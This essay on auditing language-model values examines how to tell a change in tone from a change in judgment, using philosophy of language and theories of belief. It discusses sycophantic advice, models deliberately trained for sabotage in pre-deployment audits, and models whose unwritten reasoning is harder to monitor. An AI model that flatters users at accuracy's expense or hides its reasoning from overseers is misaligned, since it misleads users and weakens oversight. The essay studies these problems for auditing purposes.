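# Separating communicative style from underlying commitments when auditing a language model's values

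## What a values audit looks for and why manner gets in the way

A values audit is meant to show what a language model treats as true, good or off limits, and whether it keeps to that when circumstances change. Most of the evidence comes from conversations in which auditors give the model questions and dilemmas and score its answers. They use the scores to predict how the model will behave in conversations they won't observe. But current chat models easily change their tone and language, so auditors have to decide for each answer whether a difference in how the model says something is also a difference in what it is committed to.

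Suppose a woman asks for feedback on a plan to sell dog food by subscription. By her own figures, she will spend $60 on advertising to win each customer, and the average customer will bring in $40 of profit before cancelling. In one conversation, the model gently praises her research and effort, then suggests that she wait to launch until she can win customers for less than they bring in. In another, it tells her in two lines that the plan loses $20 on every customer and that she shouldn't launch it.

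The two answers feel very different to receive, but both name the same flaw and advise against launching now. A third answer repeats the gentle one's praise word for word, but it mentions the advertising bill only as something to keep an eye on and advises her to launch in spring and learn along the way. Someone skimming for tone would not tell the two gentle answers apart, though she could lose her savings by following the third.

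A version of this case appears in *Claude's values across models and languages*, a July 2026 study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The study found that the values Claude expresses vary across 20 languages. It gives the example of two people who submit the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and suggests that they may come away with different impressions of the plan's quality. Claude may have judged the plan differently in each language, or it may have reached the same judgment and framed it more warmly in Hindi. A developer would want to fix a difference in judgment but might be happy to leave a difference in framing alone.

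Linguists call the variety of language suited to a situation its *register*, such as formal, casual, technical or consoling. *Manner* is broader and covers everything about how a model says something, including register, tone, politeness, length, layout and the choice between Hindi and Russian. *Content* is what the model asserts, recommends or refuses, regardless of manner. In the dog-food case, the $20 loss and the advice to wait are content. The praise for her effort is mostly manner, but it would become content if it extended to the plan.

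A *commitment* is a belief or value that a model's answers and choices express stably enough to predict its behaviour in new cases. This definition applies whether or not the model feels or understands anything. Advising against one bad plan isn't enough to show a commitment. If the model also advises against losing plans when the founder is in tears, and when the business sells software instead of dog food, an auditor can start to speak of a commitment to candour about money. *Sycophancy* is sacrificing accuracy or independent judgment to agree with or flatter the user. The advice to launch in spring would be sycophantic if the model gave it because the founder sounded hopeful.

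### How a chat model comes by its habits

A developer first trains the model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. The model learns how consultants write, how friends console each other and how strangers argue on forums, along with the opinions that tend to go with each. The developer then *fine-tunes* the model, which means training it further on a chosen set of examples. The developer supplies good answers to imitate, or rewards answers that people or other models rate highly, until the model answers most questions as something like a single character.

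Anthropic calls part of this work character training. It also has a constitution, a long document about how Claude should behave and what values it should have, which it uses to create synthetic training data, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The model also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before a conversation. An article in Lawfare, a legal and security publication, draws a rough distinction between system prompts, which generally spell out a model's tone, and constitutions, which set high-level values and depend on how well the lab trains the model to follow them.

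The division between style and values is less clear inside the network. Fine-tuning adjusts the same parameters whether the lesson concerns tone or honesty, and a single example answer teaches both at once. If a model is trained on ten thousand examples of feedback that is both kind and favourable, it may learn to be kind, to approve of things, or both, because nothing in the examples separates the two.

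Developers audit their own models, often before release, and outside researchers audit the models they can access. On the *Alignment Science Blog*, Anthropic's researchers describe testing their pre-deployment audit on models they had deliberately trained to sabotage the company. They have also built two tools, Petri and Bloom, that automate tests of behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, one team both develops Claude's persona and tests whether the models stay honest and harmless across a broad range of circumstances. The people who decide how Claude should sound are therefore at least close colleagues of those who test its behaviour.

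OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave, and it scores the models against that document. The scoring includes personality, tone and approach. Overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. All three models are older than the company's current ones, and the scores predate the latest rewrite of the Spec. An overall score is useful for tracking progress, but it combines style with values, which an auditor has to separate, so a two-point drop could come from clumsier phrasing or from worse judgment.

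### Two errors

An auditor can mistake a change of tone for a change of values. Suppose a model gives two users the same advice, bluntly to one and gently to the other. The auditor may read the two answers side by side, or pass them to a *model grader* (a language model that labels or scores another model's answers), and record that the model supports some users and is harsh with others. If the developer believes this finding, it may train the model to use the same tone with everyone. Users would then lose something they value, since a grieving person and an engineer fixing a bug are both better off with a tone that suits them. The retraining could also disturb judgment that was sound.

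The opposite error is to mistake a steady tone for steady values. Suppose a model always sounds calm, courteous, and slightly professional. It advises the dog-food seller to wait. But when a second founder brings the same figures and mentions that he has already quit his job, the model tells him in the same tone that his prospects look good. An auditor who looks for a consistent character will find one and pass the model. This error is probably more dangerous than a false alarm, because a false alarm at least sends people back to the transcripts, where they can discover that the advice never changed, while nobody has a reason to check after a clean report.

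Reducing either error tends to increase the other. An auditor who counts every difference in wording will raise many false alarms, but one who accepts anything that sounds like the usual Claude or GPT will miss real differences in values, as in the second founder's case. Better tests help by changing only details that should not affect the answer and checking whether it stays the same.

Even with a good test, courtesy is hard to separate from sycophancy because both respond to the same cues. If a user writes that she is nervous about showing anyone her plan, a considerate model softens its delivery but not its verdict, while a sycophantic one softens the verdict too. But softening the delivery can gradually soften the verdict as well. If the $20 loss appears in the fifth paragraph, after four paragraphs of encouragement, the reply has included it, but she may still come away believing that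 the model liked her plan.

### What the developers say they want

Both companies say they want models whose judgment carries over to situations that nobody wrote a rule for. When Anthropic published its new constitution in January 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted a spokesperson saying that models need to "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules". Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) quotes a line from the constitution in which Anthropic hopes that Claude will interpret itself in ways that help it to be "stable and existentially secure". That line concerns how Claude understands itself more than any particular answer it gives. In their study of languages, Anthropic's researchers also quote the constitution on cultivating sound values "that can be applied contextually".

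This describes a steady character whose answers may differ with the situation, so an audit cannot simply demand the same answer everywhere. If the dog-food seller adds that a rich aunt is paying and that she mainly wants the experience, the advice to wait can reasonably soften, because those are facts about her decision. Her choice of Hindi over Russian is a different kind of fact. According to Anthropic, the constitution names core values such as warmth, caution and honesty without specifying how they should vary across languages, and the researchers are not yet sure how much of the variation they found is desirable. Some of it may be good manners, since conversational norms differ between languages, but it is much harder to think of a norm that would justify treating a $20 loss as a reason to launch.

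OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced the February 2025 version, described a default conversational style that was warm, empathetic and helpful, with separate guidance on formatting and delivery. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also retired most of the detailed style guidance. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI reorganised the document because models need to understand human intentions and values well enough to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, which is close to Anthropic's reasoning.

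The replacement is useful to an auditor. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), style should now adapt to what people prefer, while some defaults are stronger, including approaching questions objectively. A user or developer can explicitly ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that wish from what it thinks the person would like to hear. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes the levels behind this arrangement in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A user can override a user-level principle by explicit request, whereas guidelines are weak defaults that implicit cues can override.

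OpenAI separates style from values partly by what it takes to change the model's response. If the dog-food seller writes breezily, with jokes, a breezy reply is fine. If she asks for the best case an enthusiastic investor could make, the model may write that too, because she knows what she is getting. But if she merely sounds excited, the model's verdict on her plan should not improve. An auditor could test this directly. An auditor could also build a test from a passage Mowshowitz quotes, in which OpenAI warns against both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what a person really wants. By that standard, the model should show the seller her loss and leave the choice to her. If she decides to launch anyway and the model helps her write the advertisements, the auditor should not score that help as a change in its verdict on the plan.

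Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI drew the line between style and values in the wrong place. Two of the sections it removed or cut back as style guidance were instructions to love humanity and to be curious. He objects that neither is a mere stylistic preference and would have preferred to see both promoted. He has a point, because a model that stops caring about the people it talks to might show it in its manner, by being brusque or not asking the obvious follow-up question, well before its recommendations change.

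Anthropic's researchers list warmth among the constitution's core values, whereas OpenAI's 2025 announcement made it part of a default style. If a model turned cold while its advice stayed the same, that would be a change in values under Anthropic's list but a change in style under OpenAI's scheme. An auditor can do useful work without settling this dispute, but has to report the unchanged advice and the drop in warmth as separate findings so that readers with either view can use them.

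None of these documents is evidence of how the models behave. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The German site KIberblick sensibly concludes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) that only use will show how closely the models follow it.

*Interpretability team priorities update*, which Jack Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, reports that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic has reason to prefer the opposite finding, so the report deserves weight. If it is right, a developer can train a model to give candid feedback, watch it do so in the conversations it trained on, and still not know what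 it will do with a nervous founder writing in Hindi. By the definition above, candour is a commitment only if it extends beyond the training examples, and only tests outside those examples can show whether it does.

Asking a model to explain itself is becoming a less reliable shortcut. Lindsey also notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An auditor who reads a model's stated reasoning to find out why it went easy on one founder and not on another may find that the model never wrote those reasons down.

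## Can the same thing be said in two ways? Accounts from philosophy and linguistics

An auditor who reports that a model gave the same advice bluntly to one user and gently to another assumes that one piece of advice can take two forms. Philosophers and linguists have long argued about that assumption. Some treat manner as an addition that leaves the message unchanged. Others think that any change of words changes the message at least slightly, which would leave the auditor without a constant message to compare across styles.

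Three replies to the dog-food seller show where they differ. The blunt one is "This plan will fail," the formal one is "The proposed plan will not succeed," and the soft one is "I'd worry a little about this plan." Most people would call the formal reply a change of style, but the soft reply is harder to classify.

### Accounts that separate manner from content

The German logician Gottlob Frege distinguished the thought a sentence expresses from its colouring, which English-speaking philosophers often call tone. He told them apart by asking whether a change of wording could affect the sentence's truth. "This dog howled the whole night" and "This cur howled the whole night" are true in exactly the same circumstances, so they have the same *truth conditions*. "Cur" also conveys contempt, but a listener who is fond of the animal can't call the sentence false for that reason. As Sander (2019)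 explains in *Two misconstruals of Frege's theory of colouring*, Frege thought that speakers hint at such things without asserting them.

Colouring can be a hint, as when "Alfred has still not come" hints that someone expects Alfred, but it doesn't have to be. A French speaker who calls an old friend *tu* instead of the formal *vous* is following a social rule, not informing the friend that they are close. Sander also counts register as a typical case of colouring, with pairs such as "dead" and "deceased". By Frege's test, the formal and blunt replies to the seller express the same thought. The soft reply expresses a different thought because it is about the speaker's worry, and people can worry about plans that go on to succeed.

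Beliefs are a problem for this account. If "dog" and "cur" have the same sense, anyone who believes that dogs are adorable should also believe that curs are, but few dog lovers would agree. Sander grants that two sentences can be logically equivalent while a person believes only one of them. Similarly, a model that agrees with a statement about dogs but rejects the same statement about curs hasn't necessarily contradicted itself, since it may be rejecting the contempt that "cur" expresses. A loaded synonym is therefore a poor choice for an auditor who wants to reword a question without changing it.

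The philosopher Michael Dummett objected to Frege's account of tone because he read it as relying on the mental images that words call up, which people cannot compare with one another. Sander replies that Frege's passages about images mostly concern poetry, and that common usage determines what "cur" conveys. If Sander is right, tone is public enough for two competent readers to check each other's labels.

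The British philosopher H. P. Grice used the term *conventional implicature* for something a speaker conveys through the meaning of a word without strictly saying it. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) gives the example "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave." The speaker indicates that bravery follows from being English, but Grice would not call the sentence false if it doesn't follow. An earlier example of his was "She was poor, but she was honest." Replacing "but" with "and" removes the suggested contrast and keeps both facts. Similarly, a model could tell the seller that her customers are loyal *but* cost $60 each to win, or that they are loyal *and* cost $60 each to win. The figures are the same, though only "but" presents the cost as a drawback.

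Some philosophers doubt that conventional implicature exists. Kent Bach, for example, argues that the contrast is part of what the speaker says. An auditor doesn't need to take sides, because the contrast can affect the seller's decision even if the model only hinted at it.

The linguist Christopher Potts calls words such as "damn" and "bastard" expressives. In *The expressive dimension*, he gives them their own dimension of meaning, in which they act directly on the emotional setting of a conversation. "This damn plan will fail" makes the same prediction as the blunt reply and adds exasperation. Potts also observes that speakers struggle to say what such words mean. In *Expressives, Majoratives, and Ineffability*, Mildenberger gives the example of "John is a damn bad lawyer", which "John is a very bad lawyer" doesn't quite capture. But people also find "the" and "but" hard to paraphrase,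 and *Descriptive ineffability reconsidered* (2016) argues that this difficulty is a poor test of what kind of meaning a word has.

An auditor can delete "damn" from a prediction in a transcript without changing what is predicted. "Cur" can't be deleted in the same way, because it both names the animal and insults it, and Sander points out that Potts's formal system excludes words that do both. A word can also express the attitude of someone other than the writer. If a model writes that a neighbour believes the cur howled all night, the contempt may be the neighbour's or the model's own. An auditor who counts contemptuous words in a model's summaries of other people's opinions could easily blame the model for their contempt.

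Sociolinguists, who study how speech varies between people and situations, drew a similar distinction by studying accents. *The Linguistic Variable as a Structural Unit* (Labov, 1965) identified speech sounds in New York City that vary with the speaker's social group and with style. A New Yorker might pronounce the *r* in "fourth floor" when speaking carefully and drop it among friends. Labov called a set of such alternatives a linguistic variable and defined it as "alternate ways of saying 'the same' thing".

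According to *The meanings of social meaning*, Labov holds that this sameness makes social meaning possible. The word "floor" means the same thing whether or not the speaker pronounces the *r*, so a listener can take the pronunciation as information about the speaker. If the blunt and formal replies are alternatives of this kind, the seller learns nothing more about dog food from the choice between them, but does learn something about the adviser or the occasion.

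### Accounts on which they don't come apart

Lavandera (1978), in *Where does the sociolinguistic variable stop?*, questioned whether whole sentences can be alternatives of this kind. An *r* means nothing by itself, so dropping it can't change what "floor" means. Words and grammatical constructions do have meanings, so swapping one for another changes the meaning too. Christensen and Jensen, in *Analysing and Explaining Syntactic Variation*, illustrate her point with "They broke into the closet" and "The closet was broken into". Both can describe the same burglary, but the grammatical subject is the burglars in the first and the closet in the second. By this standard, even the formal reply differs in meaning from the blunt one, since "fail" names a bad outcome while "not succeed" only rules out a good one.

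Sankoff (1994), in *Social Interest, Linguistic Indifférence*, accepts that such differences exist but denies that they matter every time someone speaks. In ordinary talk, he argues, speakers often choose between two forms without intending the distinction, and listeners don't notice it. He admits that no objective test can show whether a speaker meant a subtle difference or just used one of two forms that would both have worked. Asking the speaker doesn't settle the question, because people can invent an intention afterwards and sincerely believe it. An auditor who asks a model why it wrote "not succeed" should expect the same problem.

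Sankoff also thinks the opposing view has done harm. Working-class speech often uses shorter grammatical forms, and linguists who assume that every difference in form has a function will conclude that this speech serves fewer functions. A model grader could make the same mistake by marking a casual answer as less careful than a formal one that contains the same warning.

Christensen and Jensen report that, in practice, many researchers count only the contexts in which swapping the forms leaves an utterance's function unchanged, though they still disagree about what counts as the same function. Others study the differences in meaning directly. Ruqaiya Hasan and Carmel Cloran found that middle-class children asked more "how" and "why" questions, relative to "who" and "what" questions, than working-class children did, and that their mothers gave fuller answers. What people say can vary with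 social group as regularly as their accents do. So if a model regularly gives fuller warnings to users who write like professionals, that regularity doesn't make the difference a matter of style.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman rejected the formula that content is what someone says and style is how they say it. In "The Status of Style" (1975), he pointed out that one historian may write about battles and another about social change. He argued that this is a difference of style even though it lies in what the historians say, and that rewording one history would not turn it into the other. He also denied that style depends on having several ways to say exactly the same thing. A model that always asks founders about money and one that always asks about their motives would differ in style in Goodman's sense, and the seller would learn different things from them.

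Goodman was explaining how style marks a work as belonging to an author, a period or a school. An auditor has a different purpose, and for that purpose a habit of asking about money counts as content because it affects what the seller finds out. Frege had said earlier, in a passage that Sander quotes, that what is essential depends on one's purpose, so a distinction that doesn't interest a logician may matter to a lover of language.

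Poetry provides the best-known case against paraphrase. In *The Heresy of Paraphrase*, the American critic Cleanth Brooks argues against treating a prose summary as the real meaning of a poem. He describes a true poem as "an experience rather than any mere statement about experience". Such a poem balances conflicting attitudes, as a play does, and a summary leaves out that conflict by giving only the conclusion.

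Currie and Frascaroli (2021), in *Poetry and the Possibility of Paraphrase*, think that Brooks's followers confuse the claim that every paraphrase leaves out some of a poem's meaning with the claim that some part of the meaning is one no possible paraphrase can capture. They accept the first claim and doubt the second. Their example is a line by T. S. Eliot about three white leopards sitting under a juniper tree. A reader understands that the leopards are in the shade, not buried in the soil, and that there are exactly three. Anyone can paraphrase these points, but a paraphrase that listed every such point would be absurdly long and would raise possibilities that the poem doesn't. In the same way, a parent who says "I have exactly two children" makes people wonder why she said "exactly".

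The same thing happens when an auditor rewords a question. Each version is likely to lose or add a shade of meaning, but different versions lose and add different things, so a model's answers to several of them are better evidence than its answers to any one. Brooks's defenders may not object to this, because advice about dog food is prose. Snaevarr, in *The Heresy of Paraphrase Revisited*, argues that typical poems can't be paraphrased but that a paraphrase can improve a piece of prose.

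Some words seem to describe and judge at once. Calling a man cruel, for example, describes how he treats others and also condemns it. Philosophers call the ideas behind such words *thick concepts*, a term that became standard after Bernard Williams used it in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Williams doubted that anyone could remove the condemnation from "cruel" and keep a neutral description that picked out the same acts. He thought that someone who didn't understand the point of condemning cruelty wouldn't know how to apply the word to a new case.

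Business advice is full of words that both describe and evaluate. Given the same figures, a model might call a seller "bold" in one conversation and "reckless" in another. The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that the description and the evaluation could be separated, so that two people might agree on what someone did and disagree on whether to condemn it. Pekka Väyrynen, in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), argues that the evaluation comes from how people use the word in conversation and isn't part of its meaning. On either view, the evaluation is more than style, because a seller who hears "bold" will still take it as encouragement.

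### How a softer tone can change the message

Much of what the seller learns from the soft reply isn't in any one of its words. Grice explained how listeners work out such messages. He supposed that people in conversation normally cooperate and expect each other to follow certain maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the occasion needs, avoid saying what they believe to be false or lack evidence for, and stay relevant. Under the maxim of manner, which concerns how they say things, they should also be clear, brief and orderly. When a speaker seems to break a maxim, listeners look for an explanation, and the conclusion the speaker means them to reach is a *conversational implicature*.

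Wording alone can convey criticism. Grice imagines a reviewer who, instead of writing that Miss X sang "Home Sweet Home", writes that she produced a series of sounds closely matching its score. Readers wonder why he avoided the word "sang" and conclude that her singing was dreadful. The formal reply carries a similar but milder risk. If the seller has been joking with the model, a sudden shift to formality may suggest to her that she has annoyed it.

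The soft reply is more like another of Grice's examples, in which someone planning a trip asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France". The answer is less precise than the traveller needs, so he infers that the speaker doesn't know the town. Similarly, if an adviser who could have said "This plan will fail" says only "I'd worry a little", the seller can infer that the adviser isn't sure. She has received a weaker criticism, although the adviser said nothing false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists both maintaining good social relations and "misleading without lying" among the uses of implicature, and a soft reply can do both at once.

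Understatement can convey a strong message in weak words. In Grice's example, someone says that a man who has broken up all the furniture was a little intoxicated, and listeners who know about the furniture understand that he was very drunk. An experienced founder who has already worked out the $20 loss might likewise hear "I'd worry a little" as an understatement. A beginner who hasn't compared her two figures needs the warning more, but she will probably take it literally.

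What an omission conveys also depends on background knowledge. In a well-known example from Grice, a teacher recommends a student for a philosophy job by praising only his English and his attendance. The reader infers that the student is no good at philosophy, because the teacher must know more and has chosen not to write it. If a model praised only the research and effort behind a seller's plan, she might similarly infer that the plan is weak. But she couldn't infer this if the model praised everyone's research and effort, regardless of how good their plans were. To judge what a compliment conveys, an auditor has to know how freely the model gives compliments.

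Grice mentioned "Be polite" as a further maxim but didn't develop it. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson did, in *Politeness: Some Universals in Language Usage* (1987). They start from *face*, the public self-image that everyone wants to protect. It includes a wish for approval and a wish to act without interference. Criticism threatens the first and advice threatens the second, so telling the seller not to launch threatens both. They estimate the weight of a threat with a simple sum:

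weight = social distance + the hearer's power over the speaker + how serious the culture considers the act

The greater the threat, the more a speaker will do to soften it. She can say bluntly that the plan will fail. More gently, she can appeal to the seller's wish for approval ("You've clearly done your research, and the advertising cost is the problem") or wish for independence ("It's your decision, but I wouldn't launch"). More cautiously still, she can only hint, perhaps by asking what each customer costs to win, or she can say nothing at all, which is the most cautious choice. A hint is polite partly because it leaves the seller free to miss the point.

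Politeness is a second possible explanation for the adviser's weak words. The adviser may be only slightly worried, or may be very worried and trying to be kind. To decide which, the seller has to guess how much this adviser usually softens bad news. She may guess well with an old friend, but she has much less to go on with a chat model whose tone changes between conversations, and two sellers could reasonably read the same sentence differently.

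Critics have challenged the claim to universality in Brown and Levinson's title. Yoshiko Matsumoto argued in 1988 that politeness in Japanese is less about protecting an individual's independence than about recognising people's places in relation to one another. If so, a form that sounds hesitant in English translation may be a routine courtesy in Japanese. An auditor who compares a model's answers in different languages can't make the same allowance for politeness in each.

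A model can phrase advice gently without seeming unsure of it. Grice observed that speakers can cancel a conversational implicature by adding words that rule it out. A model could write: "I'd worry a little about this plan. To be clear, I'm confident it will lose money as it stands, and I wouldn't launch it yet." The opening is as gentle as before, but the seller no longer has reason to think the adviser is unsure.

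### Sorting the differences

An auditor can use these accounts without deciding which is right about meaning in general. Frege's test can be used to find changes in what would have to be true, and Grice's maxims to find changes in what a reader would infer. For advice, the remaining question is whether a change would lead the reader to a different judgment or decision. The table sorts changes to the reply "This plan will fail. Don't launch it."

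| Difference | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Register, politeness or layout; the truth conditions, advice and implied confidence stay the same | "The proposed plan will not succeed. I recommend against launching it." |
| Strength | How serious or certain the problem sounds; the advice still points the same way | "I'd worry a little about this plan. It may be best not to launch." |
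| Verdict | The judgment of the plan or the recommended action | "Keep an eye on the advertising bill, and launch in spring." |

The categories depend on what the reader learns about the plan, so comparing the sentences literally isn't enough. By Frege's test, "I'd worry a little" and "This plan will fail" express different thoughts, but they can still give the same verdict. If the model follows "I'd worry a little" with advice against launching, the two differ in strength. If it stops there, and ordinary readers would take the sentence as permission to go ahead, the auditor should record a change of verdict, even though the model never recommended a launch.

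Thick words need the same care. Replacing "risky" with "reckless" may only make the criticism stronger, but replacing "reckless" with "bold" turns it into praise. Leaving out a reason can also make a reply weaker. If a reply advises waiting but never mentions the $20 loss, the seller gets the right recommendation but has less idea of how bad her position is.

Courtesy and sycophancy are hardest to tell apart in the strength category, so an auditor who can only choose "same" or "different" will hide the cases that most need attention. This category also needs the best readers. An auditor can't classify Anthropic's example of the same business plan in Hindi and Russian from an English translation alone. The auditor needs people fluent in each language to say how likely the plan sounds to fail and what they would do next.

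## What it would mean for a model to hold the same belief or value throughout

Suppose readers fluent in Hindi and Russian agree that a model gave two founders the same verdict on the same plan. The auditor now knows that the answers match, but not whether both express the same belief. The model might have learned two separate habits, or it might have been trying to please two people who both happened to want caution. Which evidence would settle the question depends on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that.

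Many people doubt that a language model believes anything. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers writes instead of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and an auditor can do the same.

### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) describes believing something as being disposed to act, think and feel in the ways people associate with that belief. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so, offer one to a thirsty guest, infer that there is beer in the house, and feel surprised to find none. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. The more of them a person has, and the more central they are, the more accurate it is to say that she believes it.

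For a model, believing that the dog-food plan loses $20 per customer would include stating the loss when asked, predicting a $20,000 loss on a thousand customers, and objecting if the founder proposed borrowing money for more advertising. A model that states the loss but then drafts her a budget showing a profit has only part of the pattern.

Some departures from the pattern don't count against the belief. A stingy man may know there is beer in his fridge and not offer any, or he may fail to answer because he doesn't understand the guest's language. A model might not mention the loss because its system prompt limits it to questions about packaging, and misreading a Hindi question about profit doesn't show that it believes something different in Hindi. An auditor has to rule out such explanations before reporting a change of belief.

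Schwitzgebel's account is especially useful for mixed cases. He describes Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. Over lunch with a friend, she sincerely denies that he does. When her son comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she accuses him and sees through his denials. She might admit it to her therapist in one mood and take it back in another. Schwitzgebel thinks we could know everything about Geraldine and still have no simple answer to what she believes, because she has no "internal chalkboard" on which the belief is or isn't written. She is confident each time, so she isn't simply unsure.

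A model that warns brisk founders about the loss but reassures tearful ones would be like Geraldine. If an auditor averaged the model's answers and reported that it was unsure about the plan, that would be misleading, because no founder received an unsure answer. It would be more useful to report which founders get which answer.

In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, Schwitzgebel extends the account to all attitudes, including valuing one thing over another. On this view, a model values candour to the extent that it speaks, advises and acts as a candid adviser would. It may do some of these and not others. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel counts people who sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent, but act as if they weren't, as another in-between case. Intellectualists hold that such people believe what they say. Marley-Payne argues against this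 position in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*. An auditor who tests honesty only by asking a model about honesty has adopted the intellectualist view, perhaps without meaning to. On Schwitzgebel's account, the auditor would also need to sample what the model says, recommends and does in many kinds of situation.

Auditors can't apply the whole dispositional account to a model, because part of it concerns conscious experiences such as surprise, and nobody knows how to check a model for those. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore and Botterill, 2023) rejects the account for people too, and questions its supposed advantage in handling in-between cases of belief. An auditor may also want to know why the dispositions occur together, since that affects whether they will still do so in untested conversations.

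### Belief as the best reading of behaviour

Interpretationists, including Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of everything it does, provided that attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) explains that this requires patterns in overall behaviour but no particular internal machinery. The view is supported by the fact that people successfully attribute beliefs to each other every day without looking inside anyone's head. But the standard may be too easy to meet, since one could predict a thermometer's behaviour by supposing that it believes the room is warm. Some interpretationists therefore add further conditions, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls supplemented interpretationism.

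Interpreters have to work out a model's beliefs and desires together. If a model praises the losing plan in Hindi, it may believe that the plan is sound, or it may recognise the loss and want to please the founder. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes models' sensitivity to small changes of wording as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that they have beliefs and desires. It suggests two replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, or a stable goal such as pleasing the user might explain the unstable answers, in which case the model sometimes says things it doesn't believe. A model with that stable goal has kept the same commitment throughout, but the commitment is to sycophancy.

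Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned interpretationism into an experiment. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, they asked 16 questions, three about how likely something was and 13 about what to do. They then supposed that a single number *z*, between 0 and 1, represented the model's degree of belief about the case, and that each yes-or-no decision followed this rule:

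log-odds of "yes" = *a* + *b* × log-odds of *z*

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Because *b* is positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The numbers *a* and *b* depend only on the question, and *z* depends only on the case. Wording that made a model more cautious in general would change *a* but not *z*.

If a model had no consistent view of a patient, a *z* inferred from some of its answers wouldn't help to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable.

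Smolin and Wilder also presented the same decision in three ways. They might tell a model to act if the probability was above one third, tell it that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offer it a bet that could win two points or lose one. Someone who wanted the best average result would act at the same probability each time. Weaker models often required a higher probability before acting when the decision was a bet, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in the experiment, largely did not show this effect.

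This is good evidence that recent models can have something that works like a single belief about a factual question, even when people ask it in different ways. But Smolin and Wilder studied one-off decisions, and they didn't compare languages or tones, or try to infer a model's values. An interpretationist auditor could extend their method by inferring a belief from a model's English answers and using that belief to predict the model's answers in Hindi.

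### Belief as an internal state

Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state that represents the world as being a certain way and guides behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* quotes Schwitzgebel's estimate that this is probably the majority view among philosophers of mind, though he rejects it. The view explains why behaviour is consistent. A founder who knows about the $20 loss, for example, acts consistently because she has stored one fact and keeps using it. The view also distinguishes an adviser who is wrong about the plan from one who is lying, even if they say the same thing.

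Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think this approach suits language models. Researchers can read and edit a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text, even though they can't pay it to bet honestly. They can also train a *probe*, a separate program that uses only the activations to predict whether the model treats a statement as true. The paper proposes four standards for deciding whether a probe has found something like a belief, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

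*Accuracy* requires the representation to be mostly right about settled facts, because true beliefs should help explain why models perform well. But a probe can be accurate for the wrong reason. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that scored over 80% on a set of common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated statements, such as "Penguins cannot fly". The probes had picked up something that coincided with truth in the original statements.

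*Coherence* requires beliefs to fit together logically and to survive rewording. For example, a model should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as equivalent. Coherence isn't enough either, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could also be coherent.

*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends carrying an umbrella in the rain. Researchers then edit its activations so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it was using the representation.

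*Uniformity* requires the same representation, read in the same way, to work across different subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. This standard matters most to an auditor comparing languages or registers. A firm might keep one set of accounts in Hindi and another in Russian. Both are accurate and coherent, the firm uses both, and today they agree. But changing an entry in the Hindi accounts doesn't change the Russian ones.

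A model could have separate stores of judgments in the same way and still meet the other three standards. Its answers would agree until further training changed only one store. If the model instead used a single shared representation, an auditor would have much better reason to expect a judgment found in formal English to hold when the model consoles someone in Hindi.

Herrmann and Levinstein discuss uniformity only across subjects, so applying it to languages and registers extends their idea. They want uniformity so that a model's beliefs can be read in areas where nobody has already checked them, and that reason applies to languages and registers too. They regard uniformity as a practical requirement, so a model that tracked truth in different ways for different subjects would still have beliefs in some sense. Better tools might also reveal order that isn't visible now.

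There is some weak evidence that models don't represent truth uniformly. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the pattern of activations marking truth seemed to differ between affirmative and negative statements about cities. If negation can change the pattern within English, switching to another language might change it too.

The four standards suit beliefs better than values. An auditor can't score the accuracy of "candour matters more than comfort", because there are no settled facts to check it against. To find a value inside a model, the auditor would have to rely on coherence, uniformity and use instead.

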